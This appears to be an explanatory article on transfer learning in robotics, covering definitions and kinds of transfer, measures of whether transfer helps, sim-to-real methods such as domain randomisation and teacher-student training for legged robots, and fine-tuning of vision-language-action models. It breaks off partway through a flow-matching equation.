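# Transfer learning in robotics and the adaptation of military systems to new missions

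## What transfer learning means for a robot

Transfer learning reuses knowledge from one setting to improve learning or performance in another. In robotics, the setting where engineers trained a system is the source, and the setting where they now want to use it is the target. Robots learn slowly, and practice on physical hardware costs money and wears down the robot, so engineers would rather not start training again whenever the robot, its surroundings or its job changes.

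A legged robot that has learned to search buildings for missing people can climb stairs, get through doorways and draw a map as it goes. If its operators then ask it to search a forest, some of its skills should carry over, such as regaining balance after a stumble or recognising a person lying on the ground, but others may not. If it has only walked on concrete, it may struggle on wet leaves, and if it has learned to avoid every surface that looks solid, it may stop in front of tall grass it could walk through.

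Forest trials with legged robots give some idea of what changes outside buildings. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) describes five field campaigns in Finland, the UK and Switzerland with ANYmal, a four-legged robot that surveyed up to a hectare of trees in under 30 minutes. Dense undergrowth was the main obstacle, and local navigation, the choice of a path through the next few metres, needed the most work. In the Swiss trials that *DigiForest* (2026) reports, the team sent an ANYmal into a plot with relatively little undergrowth because the growth elsewhere was about as high as the robot, roughly 60 cm. Mapping is also harder, because a robot corrects the errors that build up in its map by recognising places it has passed before, which is difficult where the trees look alike and hide one another. These trials describe forest conditions but don't show how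 a robot trained in buildings would cope with them.

### How robots learn

A policy is the learned function that turns a robot's observations into actions. The search robot's observations are camera images, distance readings and the angles of its own joints, and its actions are motor commands. Some policies also take a verbal instruction. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) writes such a policy as π(a | oⁿ, l), the probability of each possible action a given n observations o and an instruction l.

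Training data are the records a learning algorithm uses to adjust the policy, such as logs of earlier runs or recordings of a person steering the robot by remote control. They take a long time to collect. *When Does Legacy Data Start to Help?* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used about 17 hours of remote-controlled demonstrations for a single skill on one robot, putting a flower into a narrow vase.

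A simulation is a program that computes how the robot and its surroundings would move. Simulated data are easy to collect, and a simulated robot can fall down stairs repeatedly without damage. The simulation never matches the physical world exactly, and engineers have to deal with the difference before the robot goes outdoors.

In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error from a reward, a number that scores its behaviour. Abuibaid, Gafur and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainable Transfer Learning for Adaptive Robot Skills*, trained simulated arms to push a peg into a hole. An arm gained 100 points for a finished insertion and lost 5 for a collision or for running out of time. The reward also depended on the arm's distance from the hole and the contact force. The UR5e arm learned the task within 200,000 time-steps, while the Panda arm needed more than a million.

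In imitation learning, an expert shows the robot what to do. The robot learns from the difference between its own behaviour and the demonstration, as Santana (2025) explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) separates two main approaches. Behaviour cloning learns the mapping from states to actions directly from the recorded examples. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour, then looks for a policy that earns as much of that reward as possible. Behaviour cloning spares engineers the design of a reward and, as *LeRobot* (2026) points out, lowers the risk that comes with exploration. A robot learning by trial and error might, for example, walk off a landing.

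### Two definitions of transfer

Jaquier, Welle and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Learning in Robotics*, base their definition of transfer on an existing one from machine learning. A domain D = {X, p(X)} consists of a feature space X, the set of inputs the system could receive, and a probability distribution p(X) over those inputs. A task T = {Y, f} consists of a label space Y, the set of possible answers, and a predictive function f that assigns an answer to each input. Transfer learning uses knowledge from the source to improve the learning of f in the target, where the two differ in domain, task or both.

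The search robot's person detector fits this definition well. X contains every image the robot's camera can take, and Y has two members, "person" and "no person". Neither changes in the forest, since the camera and the question are the same. But p(X) changes, because corridors and desks become rare while tree trunks and patchy light become common. If engineers add a thermal camera, X changes as well.

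Walking fits less well. An image classifier has no influence on the next image it receives, whereas a robot that puts a foot in the wrong place alters everything it will sense a moment later. The same motor command also has a different effect in a heavier body. Jaquier and colleagues therefore add the robot as an element of its own, so that source and target each become a triple:

source = {Rₛ, Dₛ, Tₛ}  target = {Rₜ, Dₜ, Tₜ}

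R is the robot's embodiment, meaning its shape, joints, dynamics and sensors. D is the environment, virtual or physical, and T is the task, a goal the robot can reach by acting in that environment. Transfer learning uses knowledge from a source robot, environment and task to try to improve the performance of a target robot Rₜ on task Tₜ in environment Dₜ. At least one of the three differs between source and target.

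This definition is broad. Jaquier and colleagues use transfer learning as an umbrella term for imitation learning (where the "source robot" may be a human), the move from simulation to reality, and several other fields that developed under their own names. Taken literally, the definition covers almost any trained robot that leaves the laboratory. It also specifies only the aim of a transfer, not its result. A transfer can leave the robot worse off than if it had not used the source, which researchers call negative transfer.

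### Five kinds of transfer

The triple yields a simple classification, according to which elements change.

In robot transfer, only the robot's body changes. Jaquier and colleagues imagine engineers transferring a skill from ARMAR-III, a two-armed humanoid, to ALMA, a four-legged robot with an arm. Sensors are part of the body, so transferring a skill to an otherwise identical robot with an upgraded camera also counts.

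In environment transfer, the robot and the task stay the same but the surroundings change. The usual example is moving from a simulator to the physical world. Another is a robot that learned a job on land and must now do it under water. In that case, engineers first have to identify which physical parameters differ.

In task transfer, the same robot gets a new goal in the same place. A robot that can toss a box may learn more quickly to fling out a cloth, since both require fast, dynamic movement.

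In dual-mode transfer, two of the three elements change, as when experience of tossing a box in simulation helps a physical robot of the same type to fling a cloth. In 2023, Jaquier and colleagues described dual-mode transfer as largely unexplored. In triple-mode transfer, all three elements change. Their example is a person who watches a chef cook a pie in a restaurant and uses some of the technique for a cake at home. They regard triple-mode transfer as both the hardest setting and the ultimate goal of the field.

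Applied to the search robot, the classification looks like this:

| Kind of transfer | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Embodiment | A heavier legged robot with different cameras takes over the building search |
| Environment | Surroundings | The original robot looks for people in a forest |
| Task | Goal | The original robot inspects pipes in the same buildings |
| Dual-mode | Two of the three | The original robot measures tree trunks in a forest |
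| Triple-mode | All three | The heavier robot measures tree trunks in a forest |

The opening case therefore formally counts as environment transfer, but in practice the categories overlap. Jaquier and colleagues accept that walking on mountainous terrain can be a new task for a robot that learned its gait on smooth ground, and wading through undergrowth could be one too. The robot's body may also change. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* concludes that better local navigation will depend partly on the robot's shape and on sensors beyond cameras and laser scanners. A team that followed this advice would change the robot to cope with the environment, and would then have a dual-mode problem. For planning, a complete list of what differs is probably more useful than the label.

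### What passes from source to target

Knowledge can transfer from source to target at different levels of abstraction. Jaquier and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand reproducing a grasp that a different hand has mastered. At the level of joint motion, the target hand copies the joint angles with small adjustments, which works if the two hands have a similar structure. At the level of contact, it copies the places where the fingers touch the object. The hands must then have the same number of fingers, but the fingers can differ in length. At the level of outcome, only the requirement that the grasp succeed carries over, and the target hand learns its own way to meet it. A verbal instruction, such as "open the drawer", is more abstract still.

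Engineers can also choose what to transfer when a fallen log blocks the search robot's path. They could transfer the sequence of leg angles that took the robot over a step indoors, the pattern of footholds, or only the goal of standing on the far side. Alternatively, an operator could tell the robot to search the ground between the stream and the track, and let it decide how to deal with the log.

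Each move up a level removes detail specific to the source. Leg angles suit only one set of legs and one height of step, but any machine that can cross a log can use the instruction "get to the far side." Higher levels therefore transfer more widely, but the target robot has to supply the missing detail. To act on a verbal instruction, a robot needs some ability to interpret the words, a planner that turns them into steps, a set of skills such as obstacle avoidance, and controllers that drive the motors. Jaquier and colleagues call this the capability stack. They note that planners built on large language models transferred only the plan and depended on the lower levels already being in place, and that training even a limited set of low-level skills from scratch took months of data collection.

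In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a robot's gripper, which regulated only position, was replaced with one that also regulates force. The policy outputs only the desired opening for both grippers, and each gripper has a separate low-level controller that produces that opening. The old demonstrations remain usable because the policy does not directly control the hardware that changed, but someone had to supply a controller for the new gripper.

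Vision-language-action models, large models that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions, combine most of this stack in one network. Jaquier and colleagues objected in 2023 that this reduced low-level performance and that the 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2, one such model, could slow to one output per second. Wang and colleagues started from a more recent model, π0.5, and their policy predicts 60 action steps per pass. This eases the speed problem, but the robot still needs lower-level controllers.

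Abstraction can also reduce final performance. In 2020, *Learning Transferable Concepts in Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested policies that received only learned concepts in place of the full observations. On four tasks for a simulated walking agent, the change in final performance ranged from a 4% gain to a 23% loss, with losses in most cases. The paper's explanation is that the concepts discard information that the best behaviour may need.

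### Measuring whether transfer helped

Researchers judge a transfer by comparing a robot that learns in the target with source knowledge to one that learns there without it. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) sets out measures that later surveys still use. Three matter most here. The initial gain, or jumpstart, is the improvement in performance before any learning in the target. The time to threshold is the amount of learning the robot needs to reach a chosen level of performance. Final, or asymptotic, performance is the level at which the robot's performance settles as it learns.

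They can conflict. Suppose engineers train the search robot twice for the forest, once from scratch and once starting from the policy it learned for buildings, and record how often it completes a search.

| Measure (invented figures) | From scratch | With transfer | Effect of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at the start | 5% | 40% | 35 points higher |
| Trials needed to reach 80% | 1,000 | 200 | 800 fewer |
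| Final success | 85% | 82% | 3 points lower |

Transfer makes learning five times faster here but lowers the best performance the robot can reach, possibly because the policy trained in the building retains behaviors, such as a cautious gait suited to stairs, that further training in the forest never fully removes.

The result depends heavily on the threshold. At 80%, transfer is easily the faster route, but the transferred policy would never have reached 84%. Taylor and Stone criticise the measure because the choice of threshold is arbitrary. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds that a threshold near the best achievable level tests mastery of the target, while a low one tests how well the old knowledge generalises. Of the other two measures, initial gain ignores everything the robot learns afterwards, and final performance is hard to establish because it may be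 unclear when learning has finished. Final performance also doesn't show how long the robot took.

The comparison also leaves out the time spent training in the building. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) distinguishes weak transfer, which ignores time spent on the source task, from strong transfer, which counts it. In the invented example, transfer saves 800 trials in the forest. If the building policy took 2,000 trials to train and had no other use, transfer fails the strong standard because it took 1,200 more trials overall than training in the forest from scratch. If engineers can reuse the policy for three such targets, it saves 2,400 trials, more than it took to train. A team that already has a trained robot and two days to prepare it will reasonably care only about training time in the target environment.

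How long the robot will work in the target also matters. If success in the example rises in a straight line to 80% and then jumps to its final level, the transferred robot has completed about 776 searches after 1,000 trials and the robot trained from scratch about 425. From then on, the robot trained from scratch completes three more searches per hundred than the transferred one, so it needs about 11,700 further trials to catch up. The transferred robot's lower final success rate hardly matters for a search lasting a week, but it might for a machine that will patrol the same forest for years. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026), a theoretical paper on learners that face a series of tasks, reaches a similar general conclusion that expected transfer is positive only while the task is short enough for the head start to outweigh a lasting bias and the conflict between tasks.

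Whether a transferred policy ends up worse than one trained from scratch can depend on what researchers measure. Abuibaid and colleagues moved the peg-in-hole policy from the UR5e arm to the Panda in simulation. Zero-shot, with no training on the new arm, it succeeded in 78.79% of tests and took 170 steps on average. After fine-tuning, which is further training on the target, it succeeded in 97.98%, the same rate as a Panda policy trained from scratch. But the fine-tuned policy took 135 steps per episode, about 15% more than the 117 taken by the policy trained from scratch, a difference that would matter in a factory.

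A robot that can hurt itself or others should be scored on safety as well as success. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) proposes safety versions of the same measures. The safety jump-start is how much closer to an acceptable level of harm the robot starts with transfer than without it. The time to safety is the number of interactions the robot needs before it stays within that level. For example, transfer could help the search robot find many more people at the start without reducing its falls.

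All these measures suggest that old knowledge helps most early, when the robot has seen little of the target, but Wang and colleagues found something different on a physical robot whose cameras and gripper had changed. With 4.3 hours of demonstrations on the new hardware, the robot put the flower into the vase in 10% of 60 trials, and adding 17 hours of old data did not change that. With 15.6 hours of new demonstrations it succeeded in 23.3% of trials, and adding the same old data raised this to 86.7%. They infer that a robot must reach a minimum competence in the target before old data can help. That may be right, but the 15.6 hours came from a separate batch with better-trained operators and stricter filtering, so quality changed along with quantity. Every policy in the comparison also started from the pretrained π0.5 model, so the experiment measures what one more source adds to a robot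 that already benefits from transfer.

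## Moving a skill from simulation to the real world

Moving a policy from a simulator to a physical robot is the usual example of environment transfer. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) already described it as the standard way to build a learned controller for a legged robot. Simulation saves time and spares the robot from damage. They trained a walking policy on 1.2 billion simulated steps in about 24 hours on an ordinary desktop computer. At the policy's rate of 100 commands a second, one physical robot would have needed about 139 days of continuous walking to gather the same experience, and it would have fallen many times. Kumar and colleagues thought that even three to five minutes of practice on rocky ground might be impractical, because a robot that can't yet walk there would damage itself.

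The obstacle is the sim-to-real gap, the transfer gap between the simulator and the physical world. A policy trained by trial and error becomes closely fitted to the physics it was trained in. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has learned to brake at its usual weight. With a heavier load, the same manoeuvre can end in a collision.

### Where simulators are wrong

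Contact causes the most trouble. Simulators model rigid bodies moving through free space well, but they are much worse at modelling a foot sinking into soft ground. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) judged that the technology of the time was severely limited in simulating yielding contact, slippage and crumbling terrain, so it could not reproduce mud, snow or thick vegetation. Making simulations more detailed doesn't easily solve this, because reinforcement learning commonly needs millions of steps, and training would take too long if each step took several seconds. Simulators also often give a whole surface one friction value, while a few metres of real forest floor may include dry bark, moss and wet stone.

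Motors don't respond instantly either. The drone simulator in Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, includes this delay:

dΩ/dt = (Ω_target − Ω) / k

Ω is the motor's current speed, Ω_target is its target speed, and k is a time constant. After k seconds, the motor has completed about 63% of the change in speed. If the real k is larger than the simulated one, every turn starts later than in training, and at racing speed the drone may hit a gate.

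Simulated sensors also differ from real ones. A simulated depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view, can return perfect distances, whereas a real one returns gaps and ragged edges. *ADEPT* (Yu, Xu and Liu, 2025) reproduces these errors by simulating how the sensor works. Its simulator renders the two infrared images that a stereo camera would take, adds noise, and computes depth by matching the images. The errors then appear in roughly the same places as a real camera's, which a simple blur doesn't achieve. Using depth images also avoids part of the problem of simulating appearance, since colours and lighting are hard to reproduce and a policy that uses colour images may depend on them.

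### Fitting the simulator to the robot

One remedy is to make the simulator more accurate. In system identification, engineers send known commands to the physical robot, record how it moves, and run the same commands in the simulator. They then look for the simulator parameters that bring the two recordings closest together:

e* = argmin over e of Σₜ ‖x_real(t) − x_sim(t; e)‖²

Here e is a list of parameters such as masses, friction and motor constants, and x is the robot's measured state, such as its joint angles. Engineers might hang the search robot from a frame, swing its legs, and adjust the simulated motors until the simulated legs swing the same way.

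The fitted part can also be a learned function. Lee and colleagues used a small neural network to represent each motor and its controller. The network's inputs are the joint's current position error and velocity, and their values 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier, so it can reproduce delays that a formula based only on current values would miss.

System identification has two weaknesses. Kumar and colleagues point out that such methods need new data from the robot for every new set-up. The data may also fit more than one explanation. Xu and colleagues note that a heavier load and higher friction can both appear as resistance to acceleration. A simulator could therefore match the recordings with the wrong mass and then give engineers wrong predictions once the ground changes.

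Swift, the racing drone built by Kaufmann and colleagues, shows what the approach can achieve when engineers know the target in advance. The team first trained a policy by reinforcement learning in simulation. The drone then flew the physical track while a motion-capture system recorded its true position. The team compared these records with the simulator's predictions and with the drone's own estimates of its position, and built models of the differences, or residuals. One model corrected the simulated flight dynamics, and another added realistic errors to the simulated perception. The team then fine-tuned the policy in the corrected simulator. In the races, Swift used only its onboard camera, motion sensors and computer.

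The track had seven gates and a 75-metre lap. Three human champions practised on it for a week and then raced Swift head to head, with drones of the same weight, shape and propulsion. Swift won 15 of 25 races, taking five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest race time, by half a second. Swift lost four races after colliding with the opponent, four after colliding with a gate, and two because it was slower.

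Swift's result was strong, but it was on one track, and the residuals depended on that environment, drone and set of sensors. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that the system can fail if the track looks different than it did in training, for instance under other lighting. Swift also hadn't learned to recover from a crash, while human pilots often keep flying if the drone still works. A team preparing a search robot for an unfamiliar forest usually can't measure the forest first, so the robot needs a policy that works across many possible forests.

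### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation trains one policy across many simulations with different parameters. Engineers choose a range for each uncertain quantity, such as friction, load or motor strength. For each practice run the simulator draws a value from every range, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to do well over all the runs together. In a slightly simplified form of the objective that Yu and colleagues give:

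θ* = argmax over θ of E_{e∼p(e)} [ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers and p(e) for the distribution from which the simulator draws its parameters. R is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is an average. The best policy is therefore the one with the highest average return over the simulations that the engineers chose to include.

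Suppose they train the search robot with friction coefficients spread evenly between 0.4 and 1.2. The coefficient is the largest sideways force a foot can exert without slipping, divided by the load pressing it into the ground. The policy might settle on a gait in which no foot pushes sideways with more than 0.35 of its load, so it would not slip on any training surface. If the robot then walks onto wet clay with a coefficient of 0.2, its feet slip because this gait regularly pushes sideways with more than 0.2 of the load. The steepest slope on which a foot can hold by friction alone also falls, from about 22 degrees at a coefficient of 0.4 to about 11 degrees at 0.2.

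Randomisation trains a policy to perform well on average across the range, but the policy may still fail under specific conditions within it. Friction between 0.4 and 0.5 makes up one eighth of the range, so a policy that fell on every surface in that band and succeeded everywhere else would still complete 87.5% of its runs. Combinations of extreme conditions are rarer still. If the simulator draws friction, load and motor strength independently, only one run in a thousand combines the lowest tenth of friction with the heaviest tenth of loads and the weakest tenth of motors.

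Randomisation doesn't guarantee that a policy will work outside the range of conditions used in training. A friction of 0.2 falls outside that range, so training never rewards or penalises what the policy does there. The robot may still cope, for example if it learned to catch itself after other kinds of stumble. But wet clay also sticks to the feet and gives way under them, and training with lower friction wouldn't teach the robot to handle either problem.

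Widening the friction range, say to between 0.1 and 1.2, forces a policy that can't tell which surface it is on to use a gait that suits all of them. If a fall is penalised much more than a slow walk, the policy may earn the most reward on average by pushing gently and taking short, careful steps everywhere, even on dry concrete. Kumar and colleagues describe this as trading optimality for robustness. In their simulated tests, a policy that relied on randomisation alone succeeded in 62.4% of episodes and covered 1.13 metres on average. A policy given the true conditions succeeded in 76.2% and covered 1.35 metres. They attribute the difference to the randomised policy's conservative behaviour.

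Training on a wide range of environments can also slow learning. Yu and colleagues argue that even if engineers could build every possible environment, many would be too hard or too easy, and training on all of them could leave the policy performing poorly. Lee and colleagues avoided this with an adaptive curriculum. As the policy improved, their program kept choosing hills, steps and stairs that the simulated robot could cross between 50% and 90% of the time.

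Engineers often choose very wide friction ranges. Kumar and colleagues used 0.05 to 4.5, and five years later *Dynamics Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion via Intrinsic Dynamics Head* (Arora and Ratha, 2026) used the same range. A coefficient of 0.2 would fall well inside it. The more serious omissions are properties the simulator has no parameter for, such as the stickiness of clay, and no choice of range can cover those.

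### Teacher-student training

A robot could walk faster on concrete and more carefully on clay if it could identify the surface. The simulator has this information, but the physical robot doesn't. Teacher-student training uses the information in simulation, then trains the robot to walk without it.

Lee and colleagues first trained a teacher policy by reinforcement learning. It received the usual sensor readings plus hidden simulator variables: the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, contact forces, friction, and any outside push on the body. Part of the network compressed these variables into a short list of numbers, the teacher's hidden state.

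They then trained a student that received only what a real robot can measure about its own body, such as joint angles, orientation and velocity, over the previous two seconds. The student learned by minimising a loss with two terms:

L = (ā − a)² + (l̄ − l)²

ā is the teacher's action and a the student's, so minimising the first term makes the student act as the teacher would. l̄ is the teacher's hidden state and l is the student's estimate of it from its sensor history. Minimising the second term makes the student recover the relevant facts about the ground from the way its body has moved. If a foot stops earlier than expected, for instance, there is probably a step in front of it.

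During this stage the student controlled the simulated robot, and the teacher supplied the correct action for every situation the student got into. A student makes mistakes that its teacher wouldn't, so if it had learned only from the teacher's own runs, it would have had few examples of how to recover from them.

Both the teacher and the memory mattered. When Lee and colleagues trained a student by reinforcement learning without a teacher, it could not walk on a slope or get over a step. In another simulated test, they pushed the robot sideways with 50 newtons for five seconds. A student with two seconds of memory drifted 35.5% less from its course than one with 20 milliseconds.

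Lee and colleagues ran the student, without further training, on two generations of ANYmal, the four-legged robot used in the forest surveys described earlier. Its training had covered only rigid ground, yet it walked through mud, snow, rubble, running water and thick vegetation. In a forest it never fell, while an earlier hand-designed controller failed frequently. On moss it averaged 0.45 metres per second against 0.20 for the hand-designed controller, and in mud 0.34 against 0.20.

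The robot was also tested with a load outside anything in its training. With 10 kg on its back, 22.7% of its weight, it could still get over steps of up to 13.4 cm, in ten trials per step height. With the older controller, it couldn't get over any step while carrying that load.

The same policy controlled how a team's robots walked in the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which robots map and search underground spaces. Two robots completed four 60-minute missions, and the walking controller never failed. The missions are better evidence of reliability than a short demonstration because nobody could physically help a robot during them. However, they total only four hours in one competition, and other parts of the system chose where to walk.

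These results are probably consistent with the warning about conditions outside the range, because mud and vegetation disturb a leg in ways that resemble things the robot did meet in training, such as slips, pushes and feet caught on steps. A policy can respond to a disturbance without identifying its cause. The most obvious limit, which Lee and colleagues state, is that their walking policy used no camera or depth data, so the robot would walk off a cliff if someone told it to. Even on safer ground, it walked fairly cautiously because it had to feel its way.

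### Adapting while the robot walks

Rapid motor adaptation, a method developed by Kumar and colleagues, uses a separate component to estimate hidden conditions. They trained a base policy in simulation with access to 17 numbers describing the environment, including the load and its position, friction, motor strength and ground height. An encoder compressed these into eight numbers that represent how the robot should change its behaviour.

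The physical robot can't measure the 17 numbers, so a second network, the adaptation module, estimates z from the last half-second of joint movements and commands. This works because a command has different effects under different conditions. If a leg moves less than the policy commanded, the robot may be carrying a load, and if it moves too freely, the foot may be slipping. The module learned in simulation by minimising ‖ẑ − z‖², the squared difference between its estimate ẑ and the true value z. On the robot, it updates the estimate ten times a second, while the base policy issues commands 100 times a second.

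Neither network changes after training. What Kumar and colleagues call adaptation is the robot selecting from behaviour it already learned, so this is zero-shot transfer. In simulation, the method succeeded in 73.5% of episodes, 11 points above randomisation alone and close to the 76.2% achieved with the true conditions. A version that tried to estimate friction, mass and the other physical values directly reached only 56.5%. The robot evidently doesn't need the exact friction coefficient as long as it changes its gait in the right direction.

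The simulated tests went slightly beyond the training ranges, with friction up to 6.0 instead of 4.5 and loads up to 7 kg instead of 6 kg. For the physical tests, Kumar and colleagues used the A1, a relatively cheap four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg, and ran five trials of most indoor tasks. The robot carried up to 12 kg, twice the heaviest load in training, with a high success rate. With the adaptation module switched off and more than 8 kg on its back, it rarely fell but didn't move forward.

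Outdoors, the robot crossed sand, mud and tall vegetation without failing. It succeeded in 70% of trials on the steps of a hiking trail and 80% on piles of cement and pebbles. In a separate test with plastic-covered feet on an oily sheet, it succeeded in 90% of runs. The failures came from sudden drops on the way downstairs and from rocks that blocked several legs at once. The outdoor percentages are hard to assess because the main paper doesn't report the number of outdoor trials. Kumar and colleagues concluded that a reliable walking robot also needs vision, since it can't detect a drop ahead from half a second of joint movements.

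Xu and colleagues object more broadly that the adaptation module learns to recognise differences in the quantities engineers chose in advance to vary, so it may fail when something else changes or when several things change together. Xu and colleagues propose grouping situations by their effect on the robot's movement instead of by physical parameters, and report better results than earlier methods under severe changes. Their evidence comes from simulation benchmarks, so it supports their objection more than it shows that their method works on hardware.

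### Recent tests outside the training range

Yu and colleagues ran long field trials with a wheeled robot, the Clearpath Jackal. Their program uses a diffusion model, a type of generative network, to create new, natural-looking training terrain as the policy improves. In simulated tests with noisy sensors, the resulting policy reached its goal in 87% of runs, compared with 43% for a policy trained on terrain built from hand-set parameters.

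The physical robot then made three trips of about 1.3 km each across uneven ground, with a single distant goal for each trip and no real-world training. A person had to intervene once, at a sharp turn by a road crossing. The robot also couldn't make large turns over a long route unless someone supplied intermediate points. These trials show that the policy could keep going in the field. They are weaker evidence of how it handles unfamiliar conditions, because nobody measured how much the real terrain differed from the generated terrain or tested another method on the same routes.

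Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CARO*, set a clearer boundary. They trained a four-legged robot only on flat ground and with at most 3 kg of added weight, then tested it beyond both limits. Their method gives the policy one extra signal, computed for each joint:

r = M(q)q̈ + h(q, q̇) − τ

q is the joint position, and the dots denote velocity and acceleration. The first two terms give the torque, or turning force, that a simplified model of the robot would need to produce the observed movement. τ is the torque that the controller commanded. A change in r suggests that the load or the contact with the ground has changed, though it doesn't identify the cause.

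Yang and colleagues tested the physical robot by raising its load half a kilogram at a time. Their policy walked steadily with 8.5 kg, while a plain policy with the same training conditions fell at 6.5 kg. The plain policy had presumably managed 6 kg, twice its training maximum, so performance doesn't necessarily collapse at the edge of the training range. They don't report how many times they repeated this test. When they dropped the robot from a 20 cm platform, which it had never experienced in training, the new policy landed safely all three times and the plain one fell every time. Three landings are weak evidence of reliability, though, because a policy that fails one landing in three would still succeed three times in a row about 30% of the time.

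The new policy also crossed gravel, sand, grass and stepping stones with a 2.5 kg load. That load was within the training range, so only the ground was new. Again, there are no trial counts.

Their simulations are much larger, with 1,024 runs for each combination of terrain and load. When the robot's body weighed three times its normal amount, the new policy succeeded in 64.5% of runs, compared with 36.4% for their own version of rapid motor adaptation and 0% for the plain policy. On rough slopes, averaged over all loads, rapid motor adaptation did better, succeeding in 74% of runs compared with 65% for the new policy.

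In *Learning Task-Invariant Properties via Dreamer*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a little real-world experience helps. Their robot uses a world model, a network that learns to predict what the robot will sense next. A large language model picked out properties that should matter on any terrain, such as stable footing and clearance above obstacles, and the researchers trained the world model in simulation to predict these too. They then updated the world model with a few runs on the physical robot and left the policy unchanged.

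For the physical tests they fixed a 2 kg weight to the robot's right side and ran ten trials of each task:

| Physical task | Earlier method | New method, no real data | New method, a few real runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, 16 cm | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Climb, 52 cm | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Tilted passage, 33 cm | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Crawl, 25 cm | 70% | 80% | 100% |

Most of the gain on the climb came from better training in simulation, before the robot had collected any real data. The real runs seem to have helped more in the tilted passage and the crawl, but with ten trials each, a rise from five successes to eight could easily be chance. Liang and colleagues state that the simulated test tasks used difficulty levels absent from training, but they don't say this about the physical obstacles, so it is unclear how far the physical tests lay outside the training range.

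The updated robot still failed two of its ten attempts at the tilted passage. Liang and colleagues also report that performance declines during long runs because errors in the world model's predictions accumulate. Short trials of single obstacles would largely fail to reveal this problem, which could be serious for a robot that has to search a forest for hours.

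## Reusing skills for new tasks and new robots

The walking policies described so far each did one job on one type of robot, and mainly the ground changed. Transfer to a new task or a new body usually requires more varied source data. Engineers commonly pretrain one large model on recordings of many tasks, often from several types of robot. They then prepare it for the target task or robot by either giving it instructions in words or fine-tuning it on a little target data.

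Companies have begun to sell this recipe. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a beta service in which customers upload their own recordings. The company fine-tunes its latest model on these recordings and runs the tuned model on its own computers, which the robot contacts over a network. Customers still have to connect and adjust the robot, test it on site and deal with its failures, as 中村 (Nakamura, 2026) points out in *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業*.

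### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning is ordinary training that starts from the pretrained model instead of from random numbers. In imitation learning, the software compares the model's actions with those in the target demonstrations and repeatedly applies:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

θ again stands for the adjustable numbers, or weights. L measures the model's error on the demonstrations, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η sets the size of each step.

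Full fine-tuning can change every weight. This gives the model the most flexibility to fit the target, but the computer has to store a gradient, and usually some running averages, for each of several billion weights. The new training may also erase old skills.

Low-rank adapters are a cheaper alternative. Most of a large model's weights sit in matrices, grids of numbers by which each layer multiplies its input. Engineers freeze a matrix W and train only a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

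W′ = W + BA

Suppose W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which contains about 16.8 million numbers. With rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as W contains. BA is as large as W and can change every number in it, but not independently, because it reduces the layer's 4,096 inputs to 16 values and computes all its changes from those. That may be enough for a fairly uniform adjustment, such as closing the gripper a little later because the new fingers are longer, but too little if the target needs behaviour that pretraining never covered.

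Adapters suit a robot that changes jobs often. A search team could keep one large model and a small adapter for each kind of site, such as forest. Removing an adapter would restore the original model exactly.

The amount of target data varies widely. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai et al., 2026), a survey from the Japanese research institute AIST, lists 10 to 150 demonstrations for OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion weights that works with either method, and 100 to 1,000 examples for RoboCat, another general-purpose robot model.

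Before large pretrained models became common, some researchers trained directly for quick adaptation, an approach called meta-learning. In model-agnostic meta-learning, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017, the algorithm takes a trial step of fine-tuning on each training task i and then scores the result:

θᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

θ ← θ − β∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ)

The first line adapts a temporary copy of the model to task i. The second moves the shared starting point θ so that the adapted copies make smaller errors. The step sizes are α and β. Ordinary pretraining optimizes the weights to do well on the training tasks as they are, whereas meta-learning optimizes them to do well after one more step. Computing the second gradient requires differentiating through the first step, which takes a lot of computation for a model with billions of weights. The models described below rely on ordinary pretraining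 with far more varied data.

### From images and words to actions

In April 2026, Physical Intelligence presented *π0.7*, a vision-language-action model. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) built it from Gemma 3, a vision-language model with 4 billion weights that had already learned to relate images to text. *π0.7* takes in up to four camera views with a few seconds of history, the positions of the robot's joints, and a prompt such as "peel vegetables". The network converts all of these into lists of numbers that it can process together.

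A smaller network with 860 million weights, the action expert, uses the result to produce the next 50 commands. Most of the robots run at 50 commands a second, so these cover one second of movement. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands before it switches to a new set computed from more recent images. A simple controller moves each joint to its commanded position.

The action expert produces its commands by flow matching. In training, the software mixes a demonstrated sequence of commands y with random noise ε:

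xₛ = (1 − s)ε + sy

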